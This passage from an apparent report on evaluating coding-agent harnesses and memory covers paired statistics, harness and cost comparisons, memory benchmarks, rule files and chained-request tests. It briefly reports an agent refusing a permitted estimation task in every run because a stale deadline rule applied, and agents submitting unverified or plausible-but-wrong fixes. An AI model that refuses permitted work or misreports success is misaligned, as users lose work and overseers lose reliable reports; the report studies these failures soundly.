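variance of the mean difference = (s_x² + s_y² − 2 cov(x, y)) / n

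Here s_x² and s_y² measure how much each harness's results vary across tasks, and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how much the two sets of results vary together. The covariance is usually positive because both harnesses tend to pass easy tasks and fail hard ones. A larger positive covariance makes the comparison more precise.

Suppose harness A solves 60 of 100 tasks and harness B solves 55 of the same tasks. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. Suppose the evaluator instead pairs the results by task and finds that both harnesses solve 50 tasks, A alone solves another 10, and B alone solves another 5. The margin is then about plus or minus 7.5 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need more than three times as many tasks to get that precision.

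Pairing works only if both harnesses receive the same task. Jarmak rejected the pairing in one of her own designs because one side altered the repository before the agent saw it, even though the task names matched.

Evaluators often use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two harnesses. With 80 tasks, for example, a program draws 80 at random with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each task's results under both harnesses paired, calculates the mean difference for the draw, and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. The 95% interval spans the middle 95% of these mean differences.

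The interval is an estimate of how much the difference might have changed with another set of similar tasks. If it includes zero, the data are compatible with either harness being better, and they do not show that the two are equal. Resampling cannot measure how the harnesses would do on kinds of tasks that the original set leaves out.

### Small differences and wide intervals

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, under three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Each pairing of model and harness attempted each task once, with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit. With Qwen, Goose passed 48% of the tasks, and OpenCode and OpenHands each passed 50%. With MiniMax, Goose passed 38% and the other two each passed 46%.

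The gaps therefore ranged from 0 to 8 points. The 8-point gap amounts to four tasks, and its interval runs from 18 points in OpenCode's favour to exactly zero. The budgets also differed slightly, because Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns but OpenCode had no turn-limit setting. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns.

Harnesses with similar pass rates also failed in different ways. In 14 of its 100 runs, OpenHands failed by settling on a plausible but wrong solution, while Vats and Golev recorded no such failures for the other two harnesses. A reviewer would have to check OpenHands's work more carefully, even though its pass rate was as good as the others'.

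A more practical comparison is between a vendor's harness and a neutral one that works with many vendors' models. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared the two on 80 private tasks, 61 from a company's own repositories and 19 from programming contests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran under Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 under OpenAI's, and both also ran under the neutral deepagents. Each model attempted every task twice under each of its two harnesses.

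With Opus, the vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one, with an interval from −10.0 to +7.5. With GPT-5.5, it scored 1.25 points higher, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. The second interval is narrower, despite the same number of tasks, because the two harnesses had different results in 20 pairs of runs with GPT-5.5, compared with 36 with Opus.

The Opus interval extends almost 9 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to rule out a difference that would matter to a buyer. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it to about 4.4 points would take four times as many tasks, or 320, which is more than the 256 in Arjmandi's whole collection. Extra runs on the same 80 tasks would reduce the noise within each task, but not the variation between tasks.

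The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. The vendor's harness was 9.0 points behind on the repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the contest problems, and these differences nearly cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it, but randomly reshuffling the labels produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. The task set was also unusual because Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which the two vendors' bundles had disagreed in an earlier trial, and these made up 24 of the 80 tasks.

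### The same harness, run again

An unchanged agent passes different tasks from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, Shandong University, 2026) uses this variation as the baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that annotators had rated hardest, and four also attempted the rest. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the original fix in 71% of their attempts.

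The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified distort a comparison between harnesses less than they distort an absolute score, because every harness is run against the same tests. But a task that every harness passes or every harness fails doesn't help compare them. In the first round, this was true of 12 of the 45 hard tasks.

When Liu and Han reran the same harness on the hard tasks, a median of 13% switched between pass and fail. The median was also 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model. They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably passes and another fails. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses passed a task in both runs. The same harness passed both times in five cases and a different one passed each time in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

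These numbers also show why 45 tasks are too few. Thirteen percent of 45 is about six tasks, and only those six can favour one harness over the other. If the harnesses are equally good, each of the six is equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all six favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Even that result only just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If there were only five such tasks and all five favoured the same harness, the probability would be about 6%, which misses the threshold. With 445 tasks, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points.

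The larger set supports some claims that harnesses are nearly equal. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is much stronger evidence than an interval that only includes zero, because it shows that any difference is probably small. For single models, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses had intervals entirely within 5 points of zero.

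Even with this many tasks, a single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The clearest exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 of its runs, the model reached the length limit for a single response and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. 33 of those runs failed. The model also reached Claude Code's limit in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted it to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, its passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with cut-off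 responses causing the deficit, but the increase was not statistically significant.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported that this loss was the only clear harness effect in an earlier version of the study, which covered five models. Liu and Han then added two more models. With one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, and it did so in both runs. OpenCode had looked like the weakest of the three harnesses in the earlier data, but that ranking depended on which models Liu and Han had tried.

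### When a change of harness halves the score

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It introduces Boundary-Bench, which was built to study agents under security restrictions. The unrestricted runs cover 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three runs per task, and include a comparison of two models, each under its own vendor's harness and under the other's.

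| Model | Under OpenAI's Codex | Under xAI's Grok Build |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 71.9% | 34.5% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 76.8% | 82.0% |

Davidovich and colleagues published no intervals for these differences, but chance does not plausibly explain Luna's 37-point drop. Even if the second and third runs added no information and the results were analyzed without pairing, the margin of error would be about 14 points. Grok's 5-point difference could easily be noise.

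*Pairing Matters* (2026) covers 18 pairings of models with lightweight harnesses. It reports that the same model's score differed by up to 44 points between harnesses, and that no harness was best for every model.

The type of task cannot explain all of this, since Vats and Golev also used command-line tasks and found gaps of 8 points at most. Tuning the model to a harness is a more likely explanation. Both models in the table did best under their own vendor's harness, and a vendor may train a model on records of work in that harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness.

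Vendors' harnesses showed no such advantage in the other studies. Arjmandi could not detect one for either vendor. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better under Claude Code than under rival harnesses on the 45 hard tasks, and DeepSeek's own harness scored within the range of the other three. But the rival harnesses were general-purpose, and their developers have good reason to make them work with every vendor's models. A model may still lose a great deal in a competitor's harness even if it loses little in a neutral one. Running Luna under a neutral harness on the same 89 tasks would test this.

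A mismatch in tool formats could also explain the drop. If a model writes its file edits in a form that the harness rejects, the same error can recur at every step. Poor integration can lower scores sharply. In a study by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), also cited by Liu and Han, one harness rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it had a complete adapter to the benchmark instead of a bare-bones one. Luna cost almost as much under Grok Build as under Codex, $12.85 and $13.28 for the 89 tasks, so it probably did not just stop early. The similar cost is consistent with repeated failed edits, but also with ordinary bad work. Davidovich and colleagues offer no cause for the drop, and they point out that a new harness changes the prompt, the tools and the interface at once. Counting the rejected tool calls in the trajectories would help determine whether a format mismatch was responsible.

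The amount of text the model can see at once also matters. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how one harness manages a long session, mainly by shortening older tool results as the context window fills up. With a window of only 20,480 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The change made almost no difference with a wide window, according to Arjmandi's account of the same work.

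Perhaps a harness adds little once the model can use its tools and see what it needs, but a failure on either count can halve the score. This conjecture would explain most of these results, though OpenCode's unexplained 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does not fit it well. A team that moves a model to an unfamiliar harness should test that exact combination, because neither the small average differences nor Luna's collapse can predict how it will perform.

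### What a solved task costs

Harnesses with similar pass rates can have very different bills. The usual measure is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = total cost of all runs / number of tasks solved

The cost per solved task includes failed runs, since the user pays for those too. In two runs on the 45 hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode solved 36 at 1.36 yuan. Claude Code's cost per solved task was about three times as high, but the difference was larger for the additional solutions: it spent roughly 127 yuan more in total to solve five more attempts, or about 25 yuan each. A lead of five is also small enough that it could be noise.

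The size of the gap depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost only 3% more than the cheapest. Liu and Han attribute the differences to the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every step, what it keeps of the conversation, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task compared with Claude Code's 104, so it used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

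The cost of a run depends on caching as well as on the number of tokens. At each step the harness resends most of the same text, and providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. GLM's vendor charges 29% of the normal price for cached text, and DeepSeek charges 3%. The saving also depends on how the harness connects to the model. According to Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, open models that ran in Claude Code through OpenRouter rarely reused cached text, which made them far more expensive than the same models in another harness.

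A mistake in counting cached tokens invalidated the cost results in the first version of Arjmandi's study, from August 2026. Anthropic's harness reports input tokens without the cached ones, so the accounting program added them. The neutral harness's figure already includes cached tokens, but the program added them again. For a neutral-harness run with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 came from the cache and 50 were newly stored there, the program would record 1,000 + 900 + 50 = 1,950. A second error made it subtract only the 900, so it would charge 1,050 tokens at the full price instead of 50. The program overstated the neutral harness's costs by a factor of roughly five to eight.

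Arjmandi withdrew the original cost ratios and recalculated everything from the raw records. The neutral harness is now an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as expensive per solved task with Opus, depending on the price assumptions, and about 1.2 times as expensive with GPT-5.5. Charges to the OpenAI account matched the new estimates to within 4%. On the Anthropic account, more than a quarter of the spending remained unexplained, and 58 runs had left no usage record. Assigning all the unexplained spending to one harness or the other gives an Opus ratio as low as 0.7 or as high as 2.3, so it is still unclear which harness was cheaper with Opus.

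This episode is a reason to doubt the most striking figure in the paper by Vats and Golev, a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1,148,000 tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000. But Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks and took about 18 turns per run, so its reported total comes to only about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the opening instructions of mini-SWE-agent alone, and very little for a harness that has to keep the model up to date with a growing conversation. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out much of what the model read. Vats and Golev say accounting differences may contribute to the ratio, though they consider it robust. Some of the gap is probably real, but 40-fold is not a safe estimate of it, and is even less safe as an estimate of the difference in price.

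### Changing one part of the harness

Swapping the whole harness cannot show which part made the difference. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's capabilities roughly constant and changed only the form of its tools. The basic version had only a shell. Other versions added separate tools for common operations such as viewing and editing files, a search tool for plain-language questions, or a place to write down thoughts or hypotheses. In the last version, the agent wrote Python programs instead of calling tools. Three models each attempted 65 repository issues ten times with each of the six designs, for 11,700 runs in total.

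For any given model, resolve rates were similar across the designs, but other things changed:

- The separate tools made success more consistent. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, pass^9 (the chance that nine runs on a task all succeed) rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%.
- With the ordinary-language search, agents read a wider range of files and found more of the relevant ones, along with more irrelevant ones. Their final patches varied little more than before.
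- Python cut the number of steps by 41.6% and token use by 56.3%, because one program can do the work of several tool calls. But for Qwen3Coder-30B, pass^9 fell to 0.2%.
- The places to write down thoughts and hypotheses had little effect, since the models mostly recorded reasoning that they would have produced anyway.

The paper's summary reports the gain in consistency as "4.7×", a large ratio on a very low base. Xu and colleagues suggest that separate tools help by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which weaker models make more often. Their error counts support this, though they did not test the mechanism separately. It would also explain why strong models seem to depend less on their tools. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks.

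Few teams can do 11,700 runs each time they reword a prompt. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (September 2026), two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman, recommend small behavioural tests instead. They argue that developers often don't know why a benchmark score has moved by a few points. A behavioural test checks for one observable action. In their example, the tester asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test passes only if the agent's tool calls include a web search, regardless of how the answer is worded.

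For the agent in the invented login case, a team could write a test that gives the agent a small bug and checks whether it runs the full test suite before reporting success. Suppose the agent does so in 19 of 20 runs, but in only 12 of 20 after the team edits the harness's instructions. If the team changed nothing else, it knows the edit needs repair, whereas a benchmark score might barely have changed. Mullen and Gunderman advise running such tests in batches and tracking the pass rate over time, because single runs are noisy. For complex tasks they prefer looser checks, often with a language model as the judge, because an agent may solve the task in a sound but unexpected way.

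They also suggest letting a language model rewrite the agent's prompt until a failing test passes, with the other tests as a safeguard. This could easily produce a prompt that works for the tests and little else, so the team would need some tests that the rewriting model never sees. The article is based on the engineers' experience and gives no measurements of how well the method works.

A behavioural test can confirm that an agent does something, but not that doing it helps. Agents using the ordinary-language search would have passed a test for reading more of the relevant files, yet they resolved about as many issues as before. Mullen and Gunderman therefore recommend keeping the large benchmarks alongside the small tests.

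## Experiments on memory and on chains of requests

As with the search tool, an agent may use memory exactly as intended and still solve no more tasks. Evaluators usually test a memory system by having it store a long history of conversations and then asking about facts in it. An agent that does well on this test may still write the same patch it would have written without memory, because what it recalls is irrelevant to the bug, out of date, or easy to find by opening a file.

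A quiz also needs an answer key, but nobody can say in advance which of several hundred past observations an agent should retrieve for a particular bug. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for coding agents, therefore uses a matched design. The agent attempts each task with and without memory, using the same model, prompt, tools, computing environment and budget. Hidden tests determine whether each attempt succeeded, and the evaluator pairs the results by task, as in the harness comparisons.

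### A history in the right order

MemDev-Bench (October 2026) applies the matched design to the histories of real projects. To build it, Chen and colleagues took 555 target tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and searched each target's repository for earlier pull requests that developers had linked to the target or that had changed the same files. A merged pull request qualified only if it was merged before the target's pull request was opened. Human reviewers removed any that gave away the answer. This left 4,869 earlier tasks, about nine per target, each with a working environment and tests.

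A language model labelled each earlier task as strongly related to its target (for example, the same root cause), weakly related (useful background on the same module) or unrelated. Three engineers checked every label and kept 88% of them. Three other engineers labelled 2,270 of the task pairs without seeing the first labels, and their kappa was 0.88.

In the experiment, the agent works through the earlier tasks in date order while the memory system stores what it can. The evaluator then freezes the memory so all three attempts at the target task start with the same notes.

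The main results cover 183 of the 555 targets, all from SWE-bench Verified, and one bundle, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent worked with each of five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem), which mostly turn past work into short notes or facts that the agent can search. Each target had three versions of its history. The relevant history held 3 to 10 tasks, all related to the target. The noisy history added unrelated tasks, for a total of 7 to 21. The long history combined the related tasks with other recent work in the repository, for a total of 13 to 35.

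### Rescue and harm

Memory can help on one task and mislead on another, and an average hides this. Chen's team therefore reports two measures. Each task has three runs without memory and three with it, which makes nine possible pairs. Rescue is the share of pairs in which the run without memory fails and the run with memory succeeds. Harm is the share in which the opposite happens. If k of the three runs without memory succeed, and m of the three with memory, then for that task

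rescue = (3 − k) × m / 9

harm = k × (3 − m) / 9

Suppose the agent succeeds in one of three runs without memory and in two of three with it. Rescue is then 4/9 and harm is 1/9. The difference, 3/9, equals the rise in the success rate from 1/3 to 2/3. For any k and m, rescue minus harm equals the change in the success rate.

To leave room for both effects, Chen and colleagues chose two sets of target tasks using three earlier runs without memory. The hard set contains all 133 tasks the agent had failed at least twice, and the easy set contains 50 of the 211 it had solved at least twice. Both sets have a fresh baseline because this selection biased the earlier results. At most a third of the earlier attempts at the hard tasks could have succeeded, and some of the failures were bad luck that would not recur. When the agent attempted the hard tasks again, still without memory, it solved 35.3%.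 Measured against the earlier runs, this rebound would have looked like an effect of memory.

The table gives averages over the five memory systems.

| History | Hard: rescue | Hard: harm | Hard: solved | Easy: rescue | Easy: harm | Easy: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 35.3% | – | – | 94.0% |
| Relevant | 11.7% | 7.1% | 39.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 94.9% |
| Noisy | 11.5% | 8.0% | 38.8% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 93.5% |
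| Long | 11.7% | 7.0% | 40.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 93.3% |

On the hard tasks, memory raised scores by about 4 points. The gain is probably real, but all five systems are compared with the same baseline, which has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If that baseline scored low by chance, all five gains would look too large. On the easy tasks, the differences are less than one task in 50.

An agent that is simply run again fails some tasks it solved before, so the 7% harm figure can't be read as the share of work that memory spoiled. The published counts imply that 30 to 36 of the hard tasks had mixed results across the three fresh runs without memory. With that much variation, three further runs without memory should show rescue and harm of roughly 7.5% to 9% each. The observed harm is no higher than this, so the difference between rescue and harm is more informative than either figure alone.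 The paper has only weak evidence for its conclusion that unrelated history tends to increase harm, since harm on the hard tasks fell back to 7.0% with long histories, which contain plenty of unrelated work.

Reading the trajectories gives better evidence of harm. Without memory, the agent had solved 76 targets in all three fresh runs. Chen and colleagues examined its failures on these targets with memory and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, about 3% of all runs with memory on these targets. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component, even after finding the right files. In other cases, it relied on an assumption that no longer held, extended the fix beyond what the task needed, or kept to the remembered solution after a test had contradicted it.

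The matching analysis of gains is less convincing. Memory systems solved 8% to 14% of the 68 hard tasks that failed in all three fresh runs, compared with 0% without memory. But that 0% again results from how the tasks were selected, and a fourth run without memory would probably have solved some of them.

The team also ran 29 other memory systems once each on 150 target tasks with relevant histories. The systems solved between 46.0% and 52.7% of the tasks, compared with 47.8% without memory, and 22 of the 29 scored above that baseline. These results are consistent with a small average gain, but the best of 29 systems would lead by several tasks through luck alone.

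### Summaries or the full record

A simpler approach puts the complete trajectories of the earlier tasks into the prompt instead of using a memory system. This solved 37% to 40% of the hard tasks, about as many as the memory systems did, but it changed how the agent worked.

| Past trajectories in the prompt | Steps per hard task | Input tokens per hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 6.5 million |
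| Relevant | 142 | 16.3 million |
| Noisy | 115 | 24.1 million |
| Long | 113 | 32.9 million |

The agent's results with the memory systems were close to those in the first row. The extra tokens don't necessarily multiply the bill by five, because the old trajectories stay the same from step to step and can be cached. The token counts also leave out the tokens the memory systems used to build their notes.

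Chen and colleagues suggest that full trajectories save steps because they preserve the order of inspections, failed attempts and test results, which summaries tend to drop. The agent did make fewer searches and read fewer files. However, it also saved more steps when the added trajectories were unrelated to the task and offered little to reuse. In *VibeMemBench*, a passage of everyday sentences with no software content reduced the average number of steps for all three models that received it, in one case by 10%. Perhaps a longer prompt makes a model finish sooner, whatever the prompt contains. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text of the same length would test this.

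Without any trajectories in its prompt, the agent solved 94.0% of the easy tasks. Adding the relevant trajectories raised this to 97.3%, but the noisy set lowered it to 92.7% and the long set to 90.0%.

### Experience that has already helped once

*VibeMemBench* (September 2026) tests whether lessons from earlier tasks help with a target task, since a label can establish only that an earlier task is relevant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first worked through earlier tasks in a repository, and the results were turned into short lessons, each with a root cause, a fix pattern and a reusable point. The model then attempted each target four times without a lesson and four times with each candidate lesson. *VibeMemBench* kept a target only if some lesson raised the success rate, and it saved the best lesson. The result was 111 targets from 90 repositories, along with 3,634 past trajectories.

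Five other models then attempted the targets with and without the saved lessons, four times each.

| Model | Without memory | With the saved lesson | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
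| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

Four of the five models improved, but every interval includes zero. A small benefit is plausible, but the data are not sufficient to establish it for any one model.

In a second experiment, four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-Mem) had to find useful experience in the raw history themselves. Each was paired with three models, and in 11 of the 12 pairings the agent did no better than without memory. The exception, MemoryOS with GLM-5, gained 2.0 points, which is well within the noise. In eight pairings the agent did worse than with the everyday sentences. The 12 results are not independent, because the four systems paired with each model share one baseline. The builders blame the form of the retrieved records, mainly the amount of transcript text in them. MemDev-Bench provides some evidence against this explanation, because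 complete transcripts did about as well as summaries there.

The way the builders selected targets limits what we can conclude from either result. Suppose a lesson is useless and the model solves a target half the time with or without it. In four runs with the lesson and four without, the lesson will appear to help 36% of the time. With five useless lessons, at least one will appear to help about 70% of the time. Some of the 111 saved lessons may therefore have passed by luck, which would shrink the gains for other models. On the other hand, the builders used each target's real fix to shortlist earlier tasks and wrote the lessons with the target's description in view, an advantage no memory system has in ordinary work. They also discarded every target for which no lesson seemed to help, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a repository's past is useful.

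Two memory systems, A-Mem and Mem0, appear in the main experiments of both benchmarks. Each beat the no-memory baseline on MemDev-Bench's hard tasks by 2.8 to 6.3 points across all three histories, but fell below it on VibeMemBench by 1.8 to 5.5 points across all three models. This is probably partly because Claude Code, the agent in MemDev-Bench, could search its memory during the task, while the agent in VibeMemBench received a single record retrieved before it started. The models and tasks also differ, so the cause is uncertain. Buyers can't assume that either benchmark predicts how a memory system will do in another harness.

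### Standing instructions and the failures behind them

Many teams maintain a simpler kind of memory by hand, in text files of standing instructions such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. The harness loads these files at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) summarises the results: the files did not consistently improve resolve rates, and they raised token costs by more than 20%.

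Other studies he cites partly disagree. Lulla and colleagues found that agents used less time and fewer tokens with an AGENTS.md file. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected, and that the only individual rules that improved performance were explicit prohibitions. So a team cannot assume that its file helps or that a longer one would help more.

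But Chakrabarti, also cited there, followed 1,867 repositories and found that an instruction file more than triples in length over its lifetime, and that older instructions are less likely to be deleted. Developers usually add a rule after an agent makes a mistake, and nothing prompts them to remove it when a newer model stops making that mistake.

Three agent tools edited Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own repository of notes and scripts every day for six weeks. He recorded 118 failures and what he did about each. AGENTS.md, the file of rules for the agents, grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. He then capped its length, and the rules moved into other files.

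He replayed five of the failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each, he made two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, added only the fix to one, and ran the original task three times in each copy. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur in either copy. This does not show that the three fixes were obsolete, because in one case a written ban remained in both copies, and in another the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block. Only one replay tested the effect of removing a written rule. The rule required the agent to check for a newer decision before quoting an old one, and the agent did so in all six runs, with or without the rule.

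In the fifth task, the agent had to estimate how long a job would take, but another standing rule required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The copied repository contained past deadlines that looked imminent, so the agent declined the task in all six runs.

The failure that did return was an outdated count in the documentation. The agent left wrong numbers in all three runs without an automatic check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed with the check. A newer model may stop making certain mistakes, but any description of a changing project still goes out of date. Stale documentation made up 48 of the 118 failures, although 35 of these came from audits on a single day. When asked to look for stale statements, Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of the 47 known ones.

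This is one person's repository with three runs per condition, and the original failures involved other models. The method is its most useful contribution. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford to retest its rules whenever it changes models.

### Twenty requests in a row

The two memory benchmarks give the agent a record of earlier work and a correct copy of the code. In continuing work, the agent has to build on the code it wrote earlier, including any mistakes. BOBA-Bench (November 2026) measures the effect of inheriting that code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) cut the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Language models wrote the requests from the tests that the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code.

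The agent receives the first request, edits the project and submits its work. Each later request, up to the twentieth, opens a new conversation, and the agent carries forward only the code and the project's history of changes. After each submission, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything the earlier requests established. The agent never sees the results and does not know that it is working on a chain. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

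According to the paper's summary, the agents completed an average of 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. The 95% is close to the models' success rates on requests that start from the developers' own code, which range from 93.2% to 96.5%. An attempt at a chain counts as complete if the repository passes all of the chain's hidden tests after request 20, including tests of behaviour that existed before the chain began. Mistakes that the agent repairs along the way do not count against it. Just under 40% of attempts meet a stricter standard, which requires every request to pass when the agent submits it and no passing test to fail later.

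Independent mistakes alone would produce a drop of this size. If an agent completes each request with probability 0.95 and never repairs anything, it completes a chain with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The actual 51% is higher because the agents repaired some of their mistakes before the end. The stricter figure is the right comparison for this calculation, and it fits well. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta estimated the chance that a chain with no mistakes so far has its first one at the next request. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, this is about 2.8%. If that risk were constant, 56.8% of chains would stay free of mistakes, and 55.7% did. For all ten models, the prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual share.

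So the contrast between 95% and 51% does not show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. The stricter figure cannot show this either, because nothing after the first mistake affects it.

### How an undetected mistake carries forward

The researchers looked at requests that came directly after one the agent had failed without knowing it. These requests failed more often than requests after a success, but they also tended to be harder. To control for difficulty, the researchers had the same models attempt the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code. The comparison counts only failures of the new request's own tests, not failures left over from the earlier mistake.

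| Model | Failed after an undetected mistake | Failed from the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The damage is clear for two of the three models, though its exact size is less certain for Fable and Kimi because some settings differed between the two sides of the comparison. When the earlier requests had all passed, the models did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', with gaps between −3.6 and +0.8 points, so agent-written code is not itself the problem. This result applies mainly to easier projects, because it leaves out the many in which a model never produced a long enough run of correct work.

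Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). The agents mostly checked what they had written, which could differ from what was requested. Of the hidden tests that failed, only 27% passed again later in the chain.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three markers that a programmer can place above a function to turn it into a command, two of which had to work alone, and the agent implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for the three markers to work in combination. In its new conversation, the agent looked through the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It saw that the markers had been added in the latest commit, which was its own work, and concluded that there was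 no earlier behaviour to protect. Its redesign passed the new test but broke two tests from request 8, which were still failing at the end of the chain.

This change would have passed a test of request 9 alone. So would 38.5% of the first mistakes in a chain, because in those cases the new request works and only older behaviour breaks.

Some failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Two language models examined all 4,787 failed requests and attributed 17% to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. One such test can cause an entire chain to fail. These labels are rough, and another attempt had passed nearly all of the same requests from a correct starting point.

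### What an outside correction adds

In another experiment, the agent received a short message after each failed request, stating that verification had failed but not why. It then had one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The agent could receive up to 19 of these messages in one chain, so the gain is not the effect of a single correction, as it is sometimes described. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and the interval excluded zero for seven of them. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

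In a related test with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the bare message led to a repair about 30% of the time, and naming the failing tests raised this to about 46%. The messages came from the hidden tests, so they reported every failure those tests could detect. A person trying out the program would miss some of these failures and occasionally object to correct work. When 10% of correct submissions drew a false alarm, chain completion fell by at most 2 points.

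These results don't show whether memory would have prevented the mistakes, but an earlier version of the experiment suggests it might have helped. In that version, the whole chain took place in one conversation, so the agent still had the earlier requests or a trace of them. By a similarly strict count, Fable 5 completed 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% when every request opened a new conversation. Three other models did better by 11 to 16 percentage points in the single conversation. Cuadron and Gupta warn against treating the two versions as interchangeable, and some model settings also differed. A matched test would run the same chains with and without the earlier requests in memory and keep everything else the same.

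## Experiments under enforced access limits

In most experiments so far, the agent could do almost anything inside its container. Terminal-Bench lets it act as administrator, install programs anywhere and download from any site. Some evaluators blocked the network, but they did so to stop agents from looking up answers. Many organisations restrict all three freedoms on their own machines, for people and agents alike. An agent that starts a job by installing a missing program system-wide will succeed in a permissive container but get an error on these machines. It then has to find another permitted way to finish, and its ordinary benchmark score doesn't show whether it can.

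### Three levels of restriction

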